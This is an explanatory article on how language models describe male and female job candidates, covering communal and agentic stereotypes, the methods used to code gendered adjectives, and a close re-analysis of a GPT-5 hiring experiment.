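# How language models describe male and female job candidates: warmth and empathy, strategy and analysis

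## Which traits are stereotyped as female or male, and why do they matter in hiring?

A language model is a system trained to continue text. Most people use one as a chatbot. They type a request, called a prompt, and the model writes an answer. Job seekers ask these systems for career advice and draft letters, and employers use them to read and summarize applications, so models often describe what a candidate is like. Psychologists have long found that people describe women and men differently, and language models learn from what people have written. Several experiments have therefore tested whether a model describes a candidate differently when only the candidate's gender changes.

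One real answer gives the flavour. Ullasci (2025), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-5 the profile of a 21-year-old Italian woman, a graduate at the start of a career in "cognitive" work (the category for managers and professionals), and asked for a suitable job and three adjectives. GPT-5 suggested a junior post in user-experience research and the words "Analytical, Empathetic, Curious". Now suppose that "Female" in the prompt became "Male" and the answer came back as "Analytical, Persuasive, Curious". (This second answer is an invention, to show the kind of difference that researchers look for.)

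Neither description is unflattering, and two of the three words are the same. But the third word is about caring for people in the woman's description and about influencing them in the man's, and a recruiter filling a management job may not value the two equally. One such pair would prove little, because the same prompt can give different answers on different runs (separate submissions of the prompt). A consistent difference across many matched pairs would be better evidence. Matched pairs are prompts that are identical except for the gender cue, which can be a label, as here, a first name or a pronoun.

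Psychologists agree fairly well about where "empathetic" belongs among gender stereotypes, but not about where "analytical" does. Both words appear in a common summary of the research, which is that models call women empathetic and men strategic and analytical. That summary follows the abstract of *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the GPT-5 experiment, but the experiment's adjective counts support only the part about women.

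### Communal and agentic traits

Most research on gender stereotypes sorts traits into two groups, communion and agency, a distinction that goes back to the psychologist David Bakan in 1966. Communal traits, such as being compassionate, warm and supportive, focus a person on other people and their well-being. Agentic traits, such as being ambitious, assertive and competitive, focus a person on their own mastery and goals. Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2020) report in *Gender stereotypes have changed* that the female stereotype is mainly communal and the male stereotype mainly agentic.

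*Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) contrasts agentic and communal behaviour at work. Agentic behaviour includes speaking assertively, influencing others and starting tasks. Communal behaviour includes looking after others' welfare, helping, keeping up relationships and accepting direction. The association with accepting direction may help explain why a communal description might count against someone who wants to run a department.

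Eagly and colleagues favour social role theory as an explanation for why people associate communion with women. According to the theory, people infer traits from what they see women and men do in jobs and households. Someone who mostly sees women in caring work and men in charge will come to think of women as caring and men as forceful, whatever the individuals are like. As Madera and colleagues stress, these beliefs also become expectations about how women and men ought to behave, so people may penalise a woman who comes across as forceful.

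### Where does "analytical" belong?

Many lists of gendered words draw on the Sex-Role Inventory, which the psychologist Sandra Bem published in 1974. Respondents rate themselves on 20 masculine, 20 feminine and 20 neutral traits. The feminine traits include "affectionate", "compassionate" and "warm". The masculine traits include "ambitious", "assertive", "dominant" and "analytical".

Bem chose these items by asking student judges how desirable each trait was in American society for a man or for a woman, not what men and women are like. She put a trait on the masculine list if both male and female judges rated it significantly more desirable for a man. So "analytical" is on the list because American students in the early 1970s thought society wanted it more in men. The procedure does not show that being analytical has much to do with being dominant.

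In 2002, Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu published a stereotype content model that places social groups of all kinds on two scales: warmth, or whether a group means well, and competence, or whether it can carry out what it intends. People tend to see high-status groups as competent, and groups that compete with their own as cold. Many groups score high on one scale and low on the other. Americans in the study, for example, saw housewives as warm but not especially competent, and rich people as competent but not especially warm. In this model, "analytical" is a competence word and not the opposite of "warm". However, the competence scale included "independent" and "competitive" alongside "intelligent", and most gender researchers would call those first two traits agentic.

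Eagly and colleagues treated agency and competence as separate categories. They sorted 40 traits from opinion polls into 13 communal ones, 17 agentic ones (such as ambitious, aggressive and decisive) and 10 related to competence (such as intelligent, creative and organized). They acknowledge that agency and competence tend to go together, but agency is a much stronger theme in the male stereotype. "Analytical" was not among the poll traits, and the closest one, "logical", was classed as competence. Three of the researchers sorted the traits independently and agreed least about agency, with a kappa of .77 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with .93 for communion and .92 for competence. Madera and colleagues, by contrast, had included "intellectual" in their agentic list, along with "forceful" and "daring".

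Whether researchers classify analytical traits as masculine or as signs of competence can change what they conclude about a model. If a model describes men as analytical more often than women, a researcher who follows Bem will record a masculine stereotype, while one who follows Eagly and colleagues will record a difference in perceived competence, a separate belief that has changed a great deal since the 1940s. The fixed word lists that many studies use to count gendered language reflect the same disagreement. It is safer to count analytical traits (analytical, strategic, rational) separately.

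### What Americans told pollsters

Eagly and colleagues pooled 16 nationally representative polls, conducted from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 adults in total. The typical question named a trait and asked whether it was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. The main measure is the percentage who chose women, leaving out everyone who answered "equally". If 300 of 1,000 respondents say that women are more ambitious, 500 say men and 200 see no difference, the score is 300 out of 800, or 37.5%. A score of 50% means that equal numbers chose women and men.

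These are the averages over all the polls:

| Traits | Chose women, among those who saw a difference | Saw no difference | Trend in the share choosing women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal | 85% | 24% | Up |
| Agentic | 32% | 33% | No clear change |
| Competence | 64% | 39% | Up |
| Intelligence alone | 66% | 59% | Up |

Among people who saw a difference between the sexes, 54% thought women were more communal in 1946, and 97% did in 2018. Men's perceived lead in agency stayed about the same, even as women's participation in the labour force rose from 32% to 57%. Belief about intelligence reversed, with the share who thought women were more intelligent rising from 34% to 65% of those who saw a difference. This doesn't suggest a widespread new prejudice against men, because according to the University of Bern's *Intercultural knowledge*, only 9% of all respondents in 2018 thought women were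 more intelligent, 5% thought men were, and nearly everyone else saw no difference.

The growth in the communal stereotype is less certain than the competence trend. Pollsters moved from face-to-face interviews to the telephone and then to online panels, and once Eagly and colleagues account for this change, the growth is no longer statistically clear. The competence trend held in every check they ran. In 2018, even male respondents credited women with competence more often than they credited men.

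The polls provide little evidence about reasoning, since only two of them, in 1983 and 1989, included "logical". An analytical stereotype of men could also outlast the belief that men are more intelligent. Research that Eagly and colleagues review found men more common in occupations that require analytical, mathematical and technical skills, and women more common in those that require social skills. If social role theory is right, people who see jobs divided this way could keep associating analysis with men while telling a pollster that women are just as intelligent. None of the polls tests this. The evidence that Americans still hold these stereotypes is therefore much stronger for warmth than for analysis, with drive and ambition somewhere in between.

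### Recommendation letters, and what readers made of them

Madera and colleagues collected 624 recommendation letters for 194 applicants to eight junior faculty posts in the psychology department of one university in the southern United States between 1998 and 2006. They used a computer program to count communal adjectives (such as affectionate, helpful, kind and tactful) and agentic ones (such as assertive, confident, ambitious and outspoken).

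Letters for women used more communal adjectives and letters for men used more agentic ones, even after the researchers controlled for publications, honours, teaching and years of training. The differences were small. Communal adjectives made up 0.69% of the words in an average letter and agentic adjectives 0.81%, so a word or two could shift a letter's score. The frequency of a broader set of words about thinking, doing and achieving, such as "know", "insight" and "earn", did not differ significantly by applicant gender. This is a crude measure of analytical language, but it doesn't support the idea that reasoning words, like agentic adjectives, are more common in letters for men.

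In the second half of the study, the researchers removed the names from the letters, replaced the pronouns with "he/she", and asked six psychology professors to rate how hireable each applicant seemed. A letter one standard deviation more communal (warmer in its wording) than another got a rating about 0.28 standard deviations lower. Neither agentic wording, such as "ambitious", nor the applicant's gender was significantly linked to the ratings.

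Citations tend to omit this asymmetry. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of letters written by ChatGPT, cites Madera and colleagues, among others, for the claim that readers find candidates described in agentic language more hireable. It also credits Madera and colleagues with finding that men matched to residencies at a higher rate than women, although the letters they studied were for posts in psychology.

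The study also cannot show that warm words caused the low ratings. The applicants may really have differed in warmth, as the researchers acknowledge, or a referee with little to say about someone's research may have written about their kindness instead. The professors also rated letters without making actual hiring decisions.

The split looks different in economics. In *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023) analysed 12,000 letters for more than 3,700 candidates for entry-level posts and found that letters for women were more likely to use "grindstone" terms, which describe hard work. Eagly and colleagues classify "hardworking" as agentic, so a simple tally of agentic words could miss this pattern or even count it in women's favour.

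Whether a word like "empathetic" helps or hurts a candidate may also depend on the job. Eagly told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that most leadership roles require more agency than communion, which puts women at a disadvantage. She also said that jobs increasingly reward social skills, which makes women's reputation for communion an advantage.

### How a model comes to write such words

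A language model builds a description one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the prompt and whatever part of the answer is already there. It then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If each adjective is treated as a single step, the probability of a particular list of three is

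P(first | prompt) × P(second | prompt, first) × P(third | prompt, first, second).

The gender cue is in the prompt, so it can affect the probability of every word in the answer, even if the model has no rule about women. If "empathetic" appears near "she" more often than near "he" in the training text, the label "Female" can make "empathetic" somewhat more probable. Because the model chooses words partly at random, this difference may not be visible in a single pair of answers, but it shows up as a higher count over many runs. Developers also train their models further to give answers they prefer, which can shrink or enlarge the effect.

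Changing the pronoun in a prompt can greatly change which of two job titles a model chooses. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT answered "manager" rather than "assistant" with a probability of 0.94 when the prompt contained "he" and 0.03 when it contained "she". The gap was smaller when the choice was between "principal" and "professor", with a probability of "principal" of 0.32 for "he" and 0.07 for "she".

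Language models can describe candidates at several points in hiring. A graduate may ask for career advice, and the prompt in the GPT-5 experiment cast the model as an expert career adviser. A referee may ask for a recommendation letter. When Wan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for letters about two students, it called "Kelly" a "well-liked member" of the academic community and "Joseph" a "natural leader". Applicants use models to draft résumés and cover letters, and recruiters use them to summarise applicants or describe an ideal candidate. In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the GPT-5 study, a model given an advertisement for a junior user-experience designer described the ideal candidate as female and "Analytical, Creative, Empathetic".

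Employers can also use a model to screen applicants, scoring them before any interview, and the wording of the job advertisement can affect those scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models scored female candidates about 0.8 points lower on a ten-point scale when the advertisement used agentic language than when it used communal language. For male candidates, the drop was about 0.3 points, which could have been chance.

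## How is an adjective coded as a stereotyped trait?

Before anyone can report that a model describes women as more communal, someone has to decide which words are communal. Researchers mostly do this in one of four ways. They group the words by hand after reading them, look them up in a fixed list, measure how close they lie to gendered words in a mathematical model of meaning, or train a classifier to label whole sentences. The methods can disagree about the same text. Here is an invented description to try them on:

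> She is a strategic, empathetic and responsible nurse. She carefully analysed patient needs, was never aggressive and persuaded the hospital to open a second clinic.

### Grouping the words by hand

Open coding comes from grounded theory, a social science approach in which researchers draw their categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand. Ullasci used it in the GPT-5 experiment, where the model gave three adjectives in each of 72 answers, for a total of 216, of which 33 were different. Ullasci listed the different adjectives, counted how often each was applied to women and to men, and then sorted each by meaning into one of five classes: Strategic & Rational, Relational & Emotional, Leadership & Influence, Practical & Reliability, and Organizational & Methodical. Ullasci then ran a chi-squared test on the class totals. This test checks whether counts differ between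 groups by more than chance would produce.

Under this scheme, the nurse gets one adjective for reasoning ("strategic"), one for relationships ("empathetic"), one for reliability ("responsible") and none for leadership. "Persuaded" isn't coded because the experiment covered only adjectives.

Ullasci then coded a second set of adjectives, from an experiment in which GPT-5 described ideal candidates for real job advertisements. This time Ullasci put both "strategic" and "responsible" in a class called Leadership & Authority. Under this coding, two of the three adjectives in the same description of the nurse would count as leadership terms.

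Neither grouping is obviously wrong, because "strategic" can describe how someone thinks or how someone leads. But each word can go in only one class, and the choice of class can determine the result. In the first experiment, the leadership class had 13 uses for women and 25 for men. If the second grouping is applied to the same adjectives, and the two leadership words that GPT-5 never used again stay in the leadership class, the totals become 14 for women and 13 for men. Men still get "ambitious" and "proactive" more often, but the second grouping puts those words in classes about ambition and initiative.

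Open coding can handle words that nobody expected, such as "safety-conscious", which GPT-5 used for several men and few lists of gendered words would include. Ullasci also argues that classes drawn from the output are more valid than classes imposed from outside. The risk is that the researcher defines the classes after seeing the data. In Ullasci's procedure, the counts by gender came before the grouping, so the coder could know which words were used more for men while deciding which words belonged together. There is no sign that this influenced the classes, but a chi-squared test assumes that it didn't. Coders could avoid the problem by grouping the adjectives without seeing the counts, or by defining the classes from half of the answers and testing them on the other half.

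### Looking the words up in a list

If a word list is written in advance, researchers can't adjust it to fit their results. The best-known list for hiring comes from *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011). It combines published lists of agentic and communal words with masculine and feminine trait words from Bem's inventory and similar research, and has 42 masculine entries and 40 feminine ones. Many entries are stems followed by an asterisk, which stands for any ending, so "Ambitio*" matches both "ambitious" and "ambition". A program counts the matches and divides by the number of words in the text. If 3 words out of 200 are on the masculine list, the masculine score is 1.5%.

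For the nurse, the program finds two masculine words ("analysed" and "aggressive") and two feminine ones ("empathetic" and "responsible"). The description has 25 words, so both scores are 8%, which looks balanced. However, "aggressive" is negated in the sentence, and "analysed" refers to analysis that consists of attending to patients. The program also misses "strategic" and "persuaded" because neither is on the list.

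Gaucher and colleagues would probably defend the match on "analysed". They wrote two versions of a nursing advertisement, and the feminine one asked applicants to "consider patient symptoms" where the masculine one used "analyze". It is hard to tell from the list alone whether the two words differ in gender association or just in precision.

Some evidence supports the list as a whole. In 493 online advertisements, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated jobs and 0.70% for female-dominated ones, and a sample of 3,640 student placements showed a similar pattern. The share of feminine words did not differ significantly in either sample. Students who read masculine or feminine versions of advertisements written for an experiment guessed that women held about 43% of the jobs in the masculine versions and 49% in the feminine ones. But the masculine versions contained 8.4% masculine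 words, compared with about 1% in real advertisements, and many words changed at once. The experiment therefore can't show that "analyze" by itself would sound masculine to anyone.

#### "Analytical", "dependable" and "responsible"

On the list, "Analy*" is masculine, and "Depend*" and "Respon*" are feminine. In the administrative assistant's advertisement, "dependable and responsible" was the feminine alternative to "independent and self-reliant".

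This conflicts with the GPT-5 study. Ullasci and colleagues put "dependable" and "responsible" in their Practical & Reliability class, which GPT-5 used mostly for men, and they treat that as part of a traditional gender pattern. By the 2011 list, calling a man responsible goes against the stereotype. The conflict affects few answers, since the two words make up only 6 of the class's 58 uses. The most common words, "reliable" and "practical", are on neither side of the list, so the list doesn't support calling the class masculine or feminine.

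The table shows where seven adjectives ended up. Both columns of classes come from the GPT-5 experiments.

| Adjective | Class in the first experiment | Class in the second experiment | List by Gaucher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Strategic & Rational | Analysis & Precision | Masculine |
| Strategic | Strategic & Rational | Leadership & Authority | Not listed |
| Decisive | Strategic & Rational | Initiative & Drive | Masculine |
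| Persuasive | Leadership & Influence | Collaboration & Communication | Not listed |
| Responsible | Practical & Reliability | Leadership & Authority | Feminine |
| Reliable | Practical & Reliability | Reliability & Execution | Not listed |
| Empathetic | Relational & Emotional | Collaboration & Communication | Feminine |

Only 8 of the 33 adjectives from the first experiment match an entry on the list. Among those matches, women received 22 feminine words to men's 6, and 17 masculine words to men's 19. Coding with the list therefore confirms the difference in warmth but shows almost no difference in masculine traits, partly because the list has no entry for "persuasive" or "influential".

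Matching by word stem also causes errors. "Respon*" matches "responsible", but also "respond" and "responsibilities", a standard heading in job advertisements. "Depend*" matches "depends" in "the salary depends on experience". The masculine list also misspells "impulsive" as "Implusive", so it never matches the correct spelling.

Wan and colleagues adapted the list for their study of letters written by ChatGPT. They kept the misspelling, but sensibly narrowed "respon*" to "responsiv*", which no longer matches "responsible", and dropped "depend*". They also counted nine categories separately. "Analy*" is in Ability and Masculine, but not in Agentic. Because a word can belong to two categories, the categories are no longer independent, and a letter with many "analy*" words scores higher on both ability and masculinity.

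#### LIWC

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that psychologists use to count words by category. Gaucher and colleagues used it to count words from their own list, but it also has a large built-in dictionary, with categories such as emotion, power and achievement. The program looks up each word in the dictionary, counts it in every category it belongs to, and reports most categories as a percentage of the words in the text.

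*Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used 51 of LIWC's measures and linked 21 of them to gender stereotypes. It treated Power, Achievement and Analytical thinking as signs of the male agentic stereotype, and measures including personal pronouns, politeness and emotion as signs of the female communal one.

The analytical thinking score builds on an index that James Pennebaker and colleagues published in 2014. It rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, adverbs and negations. The idea is that formal, categorizing prose contains many nouns, while stories about people contain more pronouns and verbs. The score does not count words such as "analytical" or "logical", so "strategic" adds nothing to the nurse's score, while "she" and "was never" lower it. The measure may still be useful for studying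 style, but a high score does not mean that the text describes anyone as analytical. Because pronouns lower this score and raise the pronoun score, using more of them can make a text look both less "agentic" and more "communal".

#### Lists in other languages

A word list also can't simply be translated. English "respon*" covers "responsible" and "responsive", but German uses unrelated words for them (*verantwortungsbewusst* and, for example, *reaktionsschnell*), so a translator has to decide which one the list should cover. Many languages also mark gender in adjectives. In Italian, a woman is *analitica* and a man is *analitico*, and a program that treats these as different words will find a gender difference even when both are described as analytical.

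In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) merged gendered word forms in AI-written German résumés before looking for other differences. They replaced *Beraterin* (a female consultant) with *Berater*, and gave *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) one shared form. Gender was still detectable in the wording afterward.

### Measuring distance between words

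The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017, uses word embeddings, so nobody has to label a trait as masculine or feminine. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that a program learns from a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

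The test needs four sets of words. Suppose that X contains words typical of men's letters and Y words typical of women's letters, while A contains male names and B female names. For each word w in X or Y, the researcher calculates how much closer it lies to the male names:

s(w) = (average cosine between w and the names in A) − (average cosine between w and the names in B)

The effect size then compares the two sets of letter words:

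d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

In an example with invented numbers, X contains "ambitious" and "assertive", with s values of 0.10 and 0.06, and Y contains "warm" and "empathetic", with s values of −0.04 and −0.08. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, so the difference is 0.14. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four values, about 0.084, gives a d of about 1.7. A positive d means that the men's words lie closer to male names than the women's words do. With sets of equal size, d can't exceed 2. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researcher reshuffles the words between X and Y many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original.

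Dividing every s in this example by ten would leave d unchanged. A large effect size therefore shows that the two sets separate cleanly, but the words themselves may be only weakly gendered. WEAT also doesn't account for how often a word occurs, so "warm" has the same weight whether it appears in ten letters or a thousand.

The nurse's description has no WEAT score because the test compares words from two groups. A researcher could calculate s for each adjective in the description, but "aggressive" has the same vector with or without "never" in front of it. The value of s would also depend on the text used to train the embedding, which reflects its writers' associations.

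Choosing which words to test still involves human judgement. Wan and colleagues began with the nouns and adjectives most typical of the letters for each gender, but ran WEAT only on those that fitted one of their nine categories. This removed words such as "weekly" and "orange", which is reasonable for testing whether stereotyped words are associated with the expected gender. The score is less informative about the letters' vocabulary as a whole, since neutral words would probably have diluted it.

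### Training a classifier

A classifier can label a phrase that contains none of the words on a trait list. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built one that labels sentences as agentic or communal. They asked ChatGPT to write an agentic and a communal version of sentences from Wikipedia biographies. Two native English speakers then labelled each new sentence as agentic, communal or neutral. The final label was decided by majority vote, with the style requested from ChatGPT counting as the third vote. Wan and Chang removed ambiguous sentences and used most of the remaining 3,724 to train BERT, an older and smaller language model, to predict the label.

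In one of their examples, being "in charge of people and projects" is agentic, while being "a part of various financial teams and projects" is communal, a difference many word lists would miss. They score a whole text by subtracting the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones, so a letter with eight agentic sentences and two communal ones scores 60.

BERT labelled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 46.65% for a word list (not the one by Gaucher and colleagues). Wan and Chang conclude that such lists are too inaccurate for the task. But the test set had 199 agentic sentences and 174 communal ones, so a rule that labelled every sentence communal would also score 46.65%. The other accuracy figures Wan and Chang report for the list match that rule too. The most likely explanation is that the list rarely found a word it could use and that undecided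 sentences were labelled communal. Rarely finding a usable word is a serious weakness in a word list, but the test provides little evidence about how accurate a list is when it does find one.

ChatGPT wrote both the training sentences and the test sentences behind the 91.69% accuracy, under instructions to make them agentic or communal. Real descriptions are rarely so clear-cut. An earlier classifier by Wan and colleagues got around 90% on its own test sentences but only 66.49% on the new ones. The newer classifier might lose accuracy in the same way on letters from another model.

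The classifier would probably label the nurse's second sentence agentic, because she gets a clinic opened. Her first could get either label. The annotators could call a mixed sentence neutral, but the trained classifier has only two labels and must assign one. It processes "never" and "aggressive" together, so it could have learned how negation changes meaning, though good results on ChatGPT's paraphrases don't prove that it has.

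The instructions to ChatGPT and to the annotators described agentic language as "achievement-oriented". This is broader than assertiveness or influence, so a sentence about a brilliant piece of analysis could easily count as agentic.

### Would another coder agree?

All four methods depend on human judgement somewhere, and the usual check is to have two or more people code the same words without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement can mislead, because people sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

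kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders sort 100 words into two equally common classes, they will agree on about 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

In the GPT-5 study, one author coded the adjectives and the others checked the coding until everyone agreed. This probably caught mistakes, but the coding was not independent, because the checkers started from the first author's answers. Ullasci and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping was subjective, and they report no measure of agreement such as kappa. Independent coders might well have disagreed about "strategic" and "responsible", because both words changed class between the experiments. If kappa had been low, readers would have known not to rely on the totals for those classes. Ullasci and colleagues did publish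 the counts for every adjective, so anyone can regroup them and see which results still hold.

Wan and Chang report a very high kappa of 0.90. However, one of the three sets of labels they compared was the one ChatGPT had been prompted to produce, and the final dataset excludes ambiguous sentences. The result shows that people recognise clear examples of agentic and communal writing. Agreement about borderline sentences, which matter more in real letters, is likely to be lower.

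Coders can agree perfectly on a class that isn't meaningful. If two coders have both learned that analysis is a masculine trait, they will both put "analytical" in the same class as "dominant".

### When analysis counts as agency

That pairing is common. Gaucher's doctoral thesis on the same research, *Institutional-level Contributors to Inequality*, gives "challenge, analyze, lead" as examples of masculine wording. Kong and colleagues count LIWC's Analytical thinking and Power as evidence of the same stereotype.

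Counting agentic and analytical words together can make a difference in one look like a difference in both. If a model writes 100 descriptions of men with 40 agentic words and 30 analytical ones, and 100 descriptions of women with 20 agentic words and 30 analytical ones, the combined totals are 70 for men and 50 for women. Researchers might then report that the model describes men as more driven and analytical, even though the analytical words are split evenly.

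Combining agentic and analytical words into one class can also hide a difference. If the men get 40 agentic words and 20 analytical ones, and the women get 20 and 40, both totals are 60. A researcher who tested only the combined class would miss both differences.

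## What did GPT-5 say about matched male and female candidates?

The GPT-5 study counted leadership words and reasoning words separately, so readers can use it to check both halves of the common summary. Ullasci ran two experiments for a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, a technical university in Italy. Ullasci and colleagues published the first experiment in March 2026 and a longer paper on both in July. In the first experiment, the prompt gave a candidate's gender and GPT-5 described the candidate. In the second, the prompt contained a job advertisement, and GPT-5 had to choose the ideal candidate's gender and the adjectives to describe them.

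### Twenty-four invented graduates

For the first experiment, Ullasci created 24 candidates, all Italian graduates under 35. There was one woman and one man for each of the 12 combinations of age range (21–27 or 28–35), experience (junior, up to five years, or senior, more than five) and field. The fields were "Cognitive" (managers and professionals), "Socio-Relational" (technicians, clerks, and service and sales workers) and "Technical" (farm workers, craft workers, machine operators and labourers).

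The career-adviser prompt contained the candidate's gender, exact age, education, nationality, field and experience level, with instructions to suggest an ideal job, its industry and three adjectives that "could describe this person". The field was only a label, such as "Technical", with no detail about what that background involved. The prompt also included no name, degree subject, former employer or achievement, so GPT-5 could base its adjectives only on the labels. This makes the experiment a sensitive test of the gender label, but a real applicant's prompt would usually include a work history, which might matter much more than gender.

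Nine of the 12 pairs are true matched pairs. In the other three, the man is a year older than the woman, because Ullasci had a language model pick an exact age within each range. One year probably makes little difference. Some profiles are hard to believe, such as a 22-year-old graduate with more than five years of experience in management or a profession, but these appear among both the men and the women.

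Ullasci submitted each profile three times through the ChatGPT website in August and September 2025, with the default settings. This produced 36 answers about women and 36 about men, or 108 adjectives for each gender. The July paper reports the same counts, but the prompt printed in it doesn't ask for an industry, probably because the paper leaves out the industry results. Anyone repeating the experiment should use the prompt in the thesis.

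### Jobs and industries

GPT-5 suggested 19 different job titles, which Ullasci sorted into five classes. Jobs in product, data and research came up 12 times each for women and men. Women got more suggestions in human resources (5 to 1) and in quality and production control (9 to 6). Men got more in commercial and sales jobs (11 to 7) and in operations, technical and manufacturing jobs (6 to 3).

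A chi-squared test on these counts gives p = 0.27, meaning that if gender had no effect on the suggestions, differences at least this large would still occur about 27% of the time. The result for industry is similar (p = 0.38). The most uneven class was again human resources, with five women and one man.

Ullasci and colleagues accept both null hypotheses, which state that gender has no effect. But a high p-value only means the data don't rule out chance. With 36 answers per gender, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference.

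There were also uneven splits within the broad classes. GPT-5 suggested user-experience research, which involves finding out what users need, five times for women and never for men. The test doesn't show this difference because the job belongs to the class that was split 12 to 12. Manufacturing was also split 12 to 12, but eight of the men's answers and two of the women's were about maintenance, while all four answers about quality assurance were for women.

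These splits don't count as findings, since anyone who searches a long table for lopsided rows will find a few. But they could have affected the adjectives, because GPT-5 named the job first and "empathetic" is an obvious word for someone who interviews users or works in human resources. Those two kinds of job account for ten of the women's answers and one of the men's.

### The adjective counts

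The adjectives differed more clearly. The table gives the number of adjectives in each class, the number expected for each gender if gender made no difference, and how much the class adds to the chi-squared statistic.

| Adjective class | Women | Men | Expected for each | Added to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic & Rational | 30 | 25 | 27.5 | 0.45 |
| Relational & Emotional | 27 | 11 | 19 | 6.74 |
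| Leadership & Influence | 13 | 25 | 19 | 3.79 |
| Organizational & Methodical | 17 | 10 | 13.5 | 1.81 |
| Practical & Reliability | 21 | 37 | 29 | 4.41 |
| Total | 108 | 108 | 108 | 17.21 |

(The March paper describes these figures as numbers of candidates, but they are numbers of adjectives. There were only 12 women.)

The expected count for a class is its total multiplied by the total for one gender, divided by the total number of adjectives:

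expected = (class total × gender total) / all adjectives

For Relational & Emotional, this is 38 × 108 / 216 = 19. Each cell of the table then contributes the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count:

contribution = (observed − expected)² / expected

Women received 27 relational adjectives and men received 11. Both counts differ from the expected 19 by 8, so each cell contributes 8² / 19 = 3.37, for a total of 6.74.

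Before rounding, the contributions of all five classes add up to 17.21. The test has (number of classes − 1) × (number of genders − 1) = 4 × 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, so a total above 9.49 is significant at the usual 5% level. A total of 17.21 corresponds to p = 0.00176, or about 1 chance in 570. This probability is accurate only if all 216 adjectives are independent. They are not, because there were three answers for each profile, so the real probability could well be higher.

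A significant total shows that the overall pattern differs, but not that every class does. Relational & Emotional accounts for 39% of the total, Practical & Reliability for 26%, Leadership & Influence for 22%, and Strategic & Rational for less than 3%.

Testing each class separately against all the other adjectives leads to much the same conclusion. The p-values are about 0.004 for Relational & Emotional, 0.014 for Practical & Reliability, 0.03 for Leadership & Influence, 0.15 for Organizational & Methodical and 0.43 for Strategic & Rational. Because five tests are more likely than one to produce a low p-value by chance, a common precaution is to divide the 5% threshold by five and require p to be below 0.01. Only Relational & Emotional meets that stricter threshold.

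### Were the men "strategic and analytical"?

In the March paper's table, GPT-5 gave women 30 adjectives from the Strategic & Rational class and men 25. It used "analytical" 13 times for women and 11 times for men, and "strategic" 7 times for women and 4 times for men. The common summary comes from the paper's abstract, and its second half, about "strategic and analytical" men, does not match these counts.

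These differences are too small to show that GPT-5 considers women more analytical, so it is reasonable to conclude that the experiment found no clear difference in analytical traits. The small difference it did find is in the opposite direction from the abstract's claim.

The same paper's results section reports that women received more relational adjectives and men received more adjectives about leadership and practical reliability, which matches the counts. The claim that GPT-5 described men as analytical appears only in the abstract and conclusion, and the July paper repeats it almost word for word. People who cite the study from its abstract will therefore pass on a finding that isn't in its data.

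Ullasci and colleagues don't explain how they got from the counts to this summary, and regrouping the classes does little to reconcile the two. Adding the Organizational & Methodical words to the strategic ones gives 47 for women and 35 for men, which is even further from the claim. Adding the Leadership & Influence words instead gives 43 for women and 50 for men, but men come out ahead only because of words such as "persuasive" and "proactive". The claim is closer to the data if the abstract used "strategic" loosely to describe people who lead, though most readers would not take "strategic and analytical" that way.

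#### One word makes most of the difference for women

An appendix to the thesis lists how often GPT-5 used each adjective. The difference in relational adjectives comes mostly from "empathetic", which appeared in 16 of the 36 answers about women and 3 of the 36 about men. GPT-5 used the other relational adjectives (approachable, collaborative, communicative and supportive) a total of 11 times for women and 8 times for men, and it called men "communicative" more often than women, by 6 to 4.

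Each profile had only three runs, so GPT-5 must have called at least six of the 12 women empathetic to reach 16 uses. This is reassuring in such a small experiment, because one or two odd profiles can't explain the result. GPT-5 often called women empathetic, but it's much less clear that it gave them relational or emotional traits in general, which is what the name of the class suggests.

Leaving out "empathetic" lowers chi-squared from 17.2 to 10.1 and raises p from 0.002 to 0.04. Some difference remains, but it's hard to conclude much from it because the answers aren't independent.

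#### Many small differences for men

No single word stands out as much for men. GPT-5 more often called them "persuasive" (10 times to 6 for women), "proactive" (6 to 3), "reliable" (12 to 8) and "practical" (10 to 8). It also called men "safety-conscious" five times and never used the word for women. "Persuasive" and "proactive" are agentic words or close to it, so the counts give some support to the idea that GPT-5 describes men as more influential. The suggested jobs may explain part of this. Men got more jobs in sales, where "persuasive" is a natural word to use, and in maintenance, where "safety-conscious" is.

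Some of the examples in the March paper are poorly chosen. The paper uses "responsible" to illustrate men's practical traits, but GPT-5 used the word three times for women and twice for men. It uses "approachable" to illustrate women's relational traits, but GPT-5 used that word once for women and once for men.

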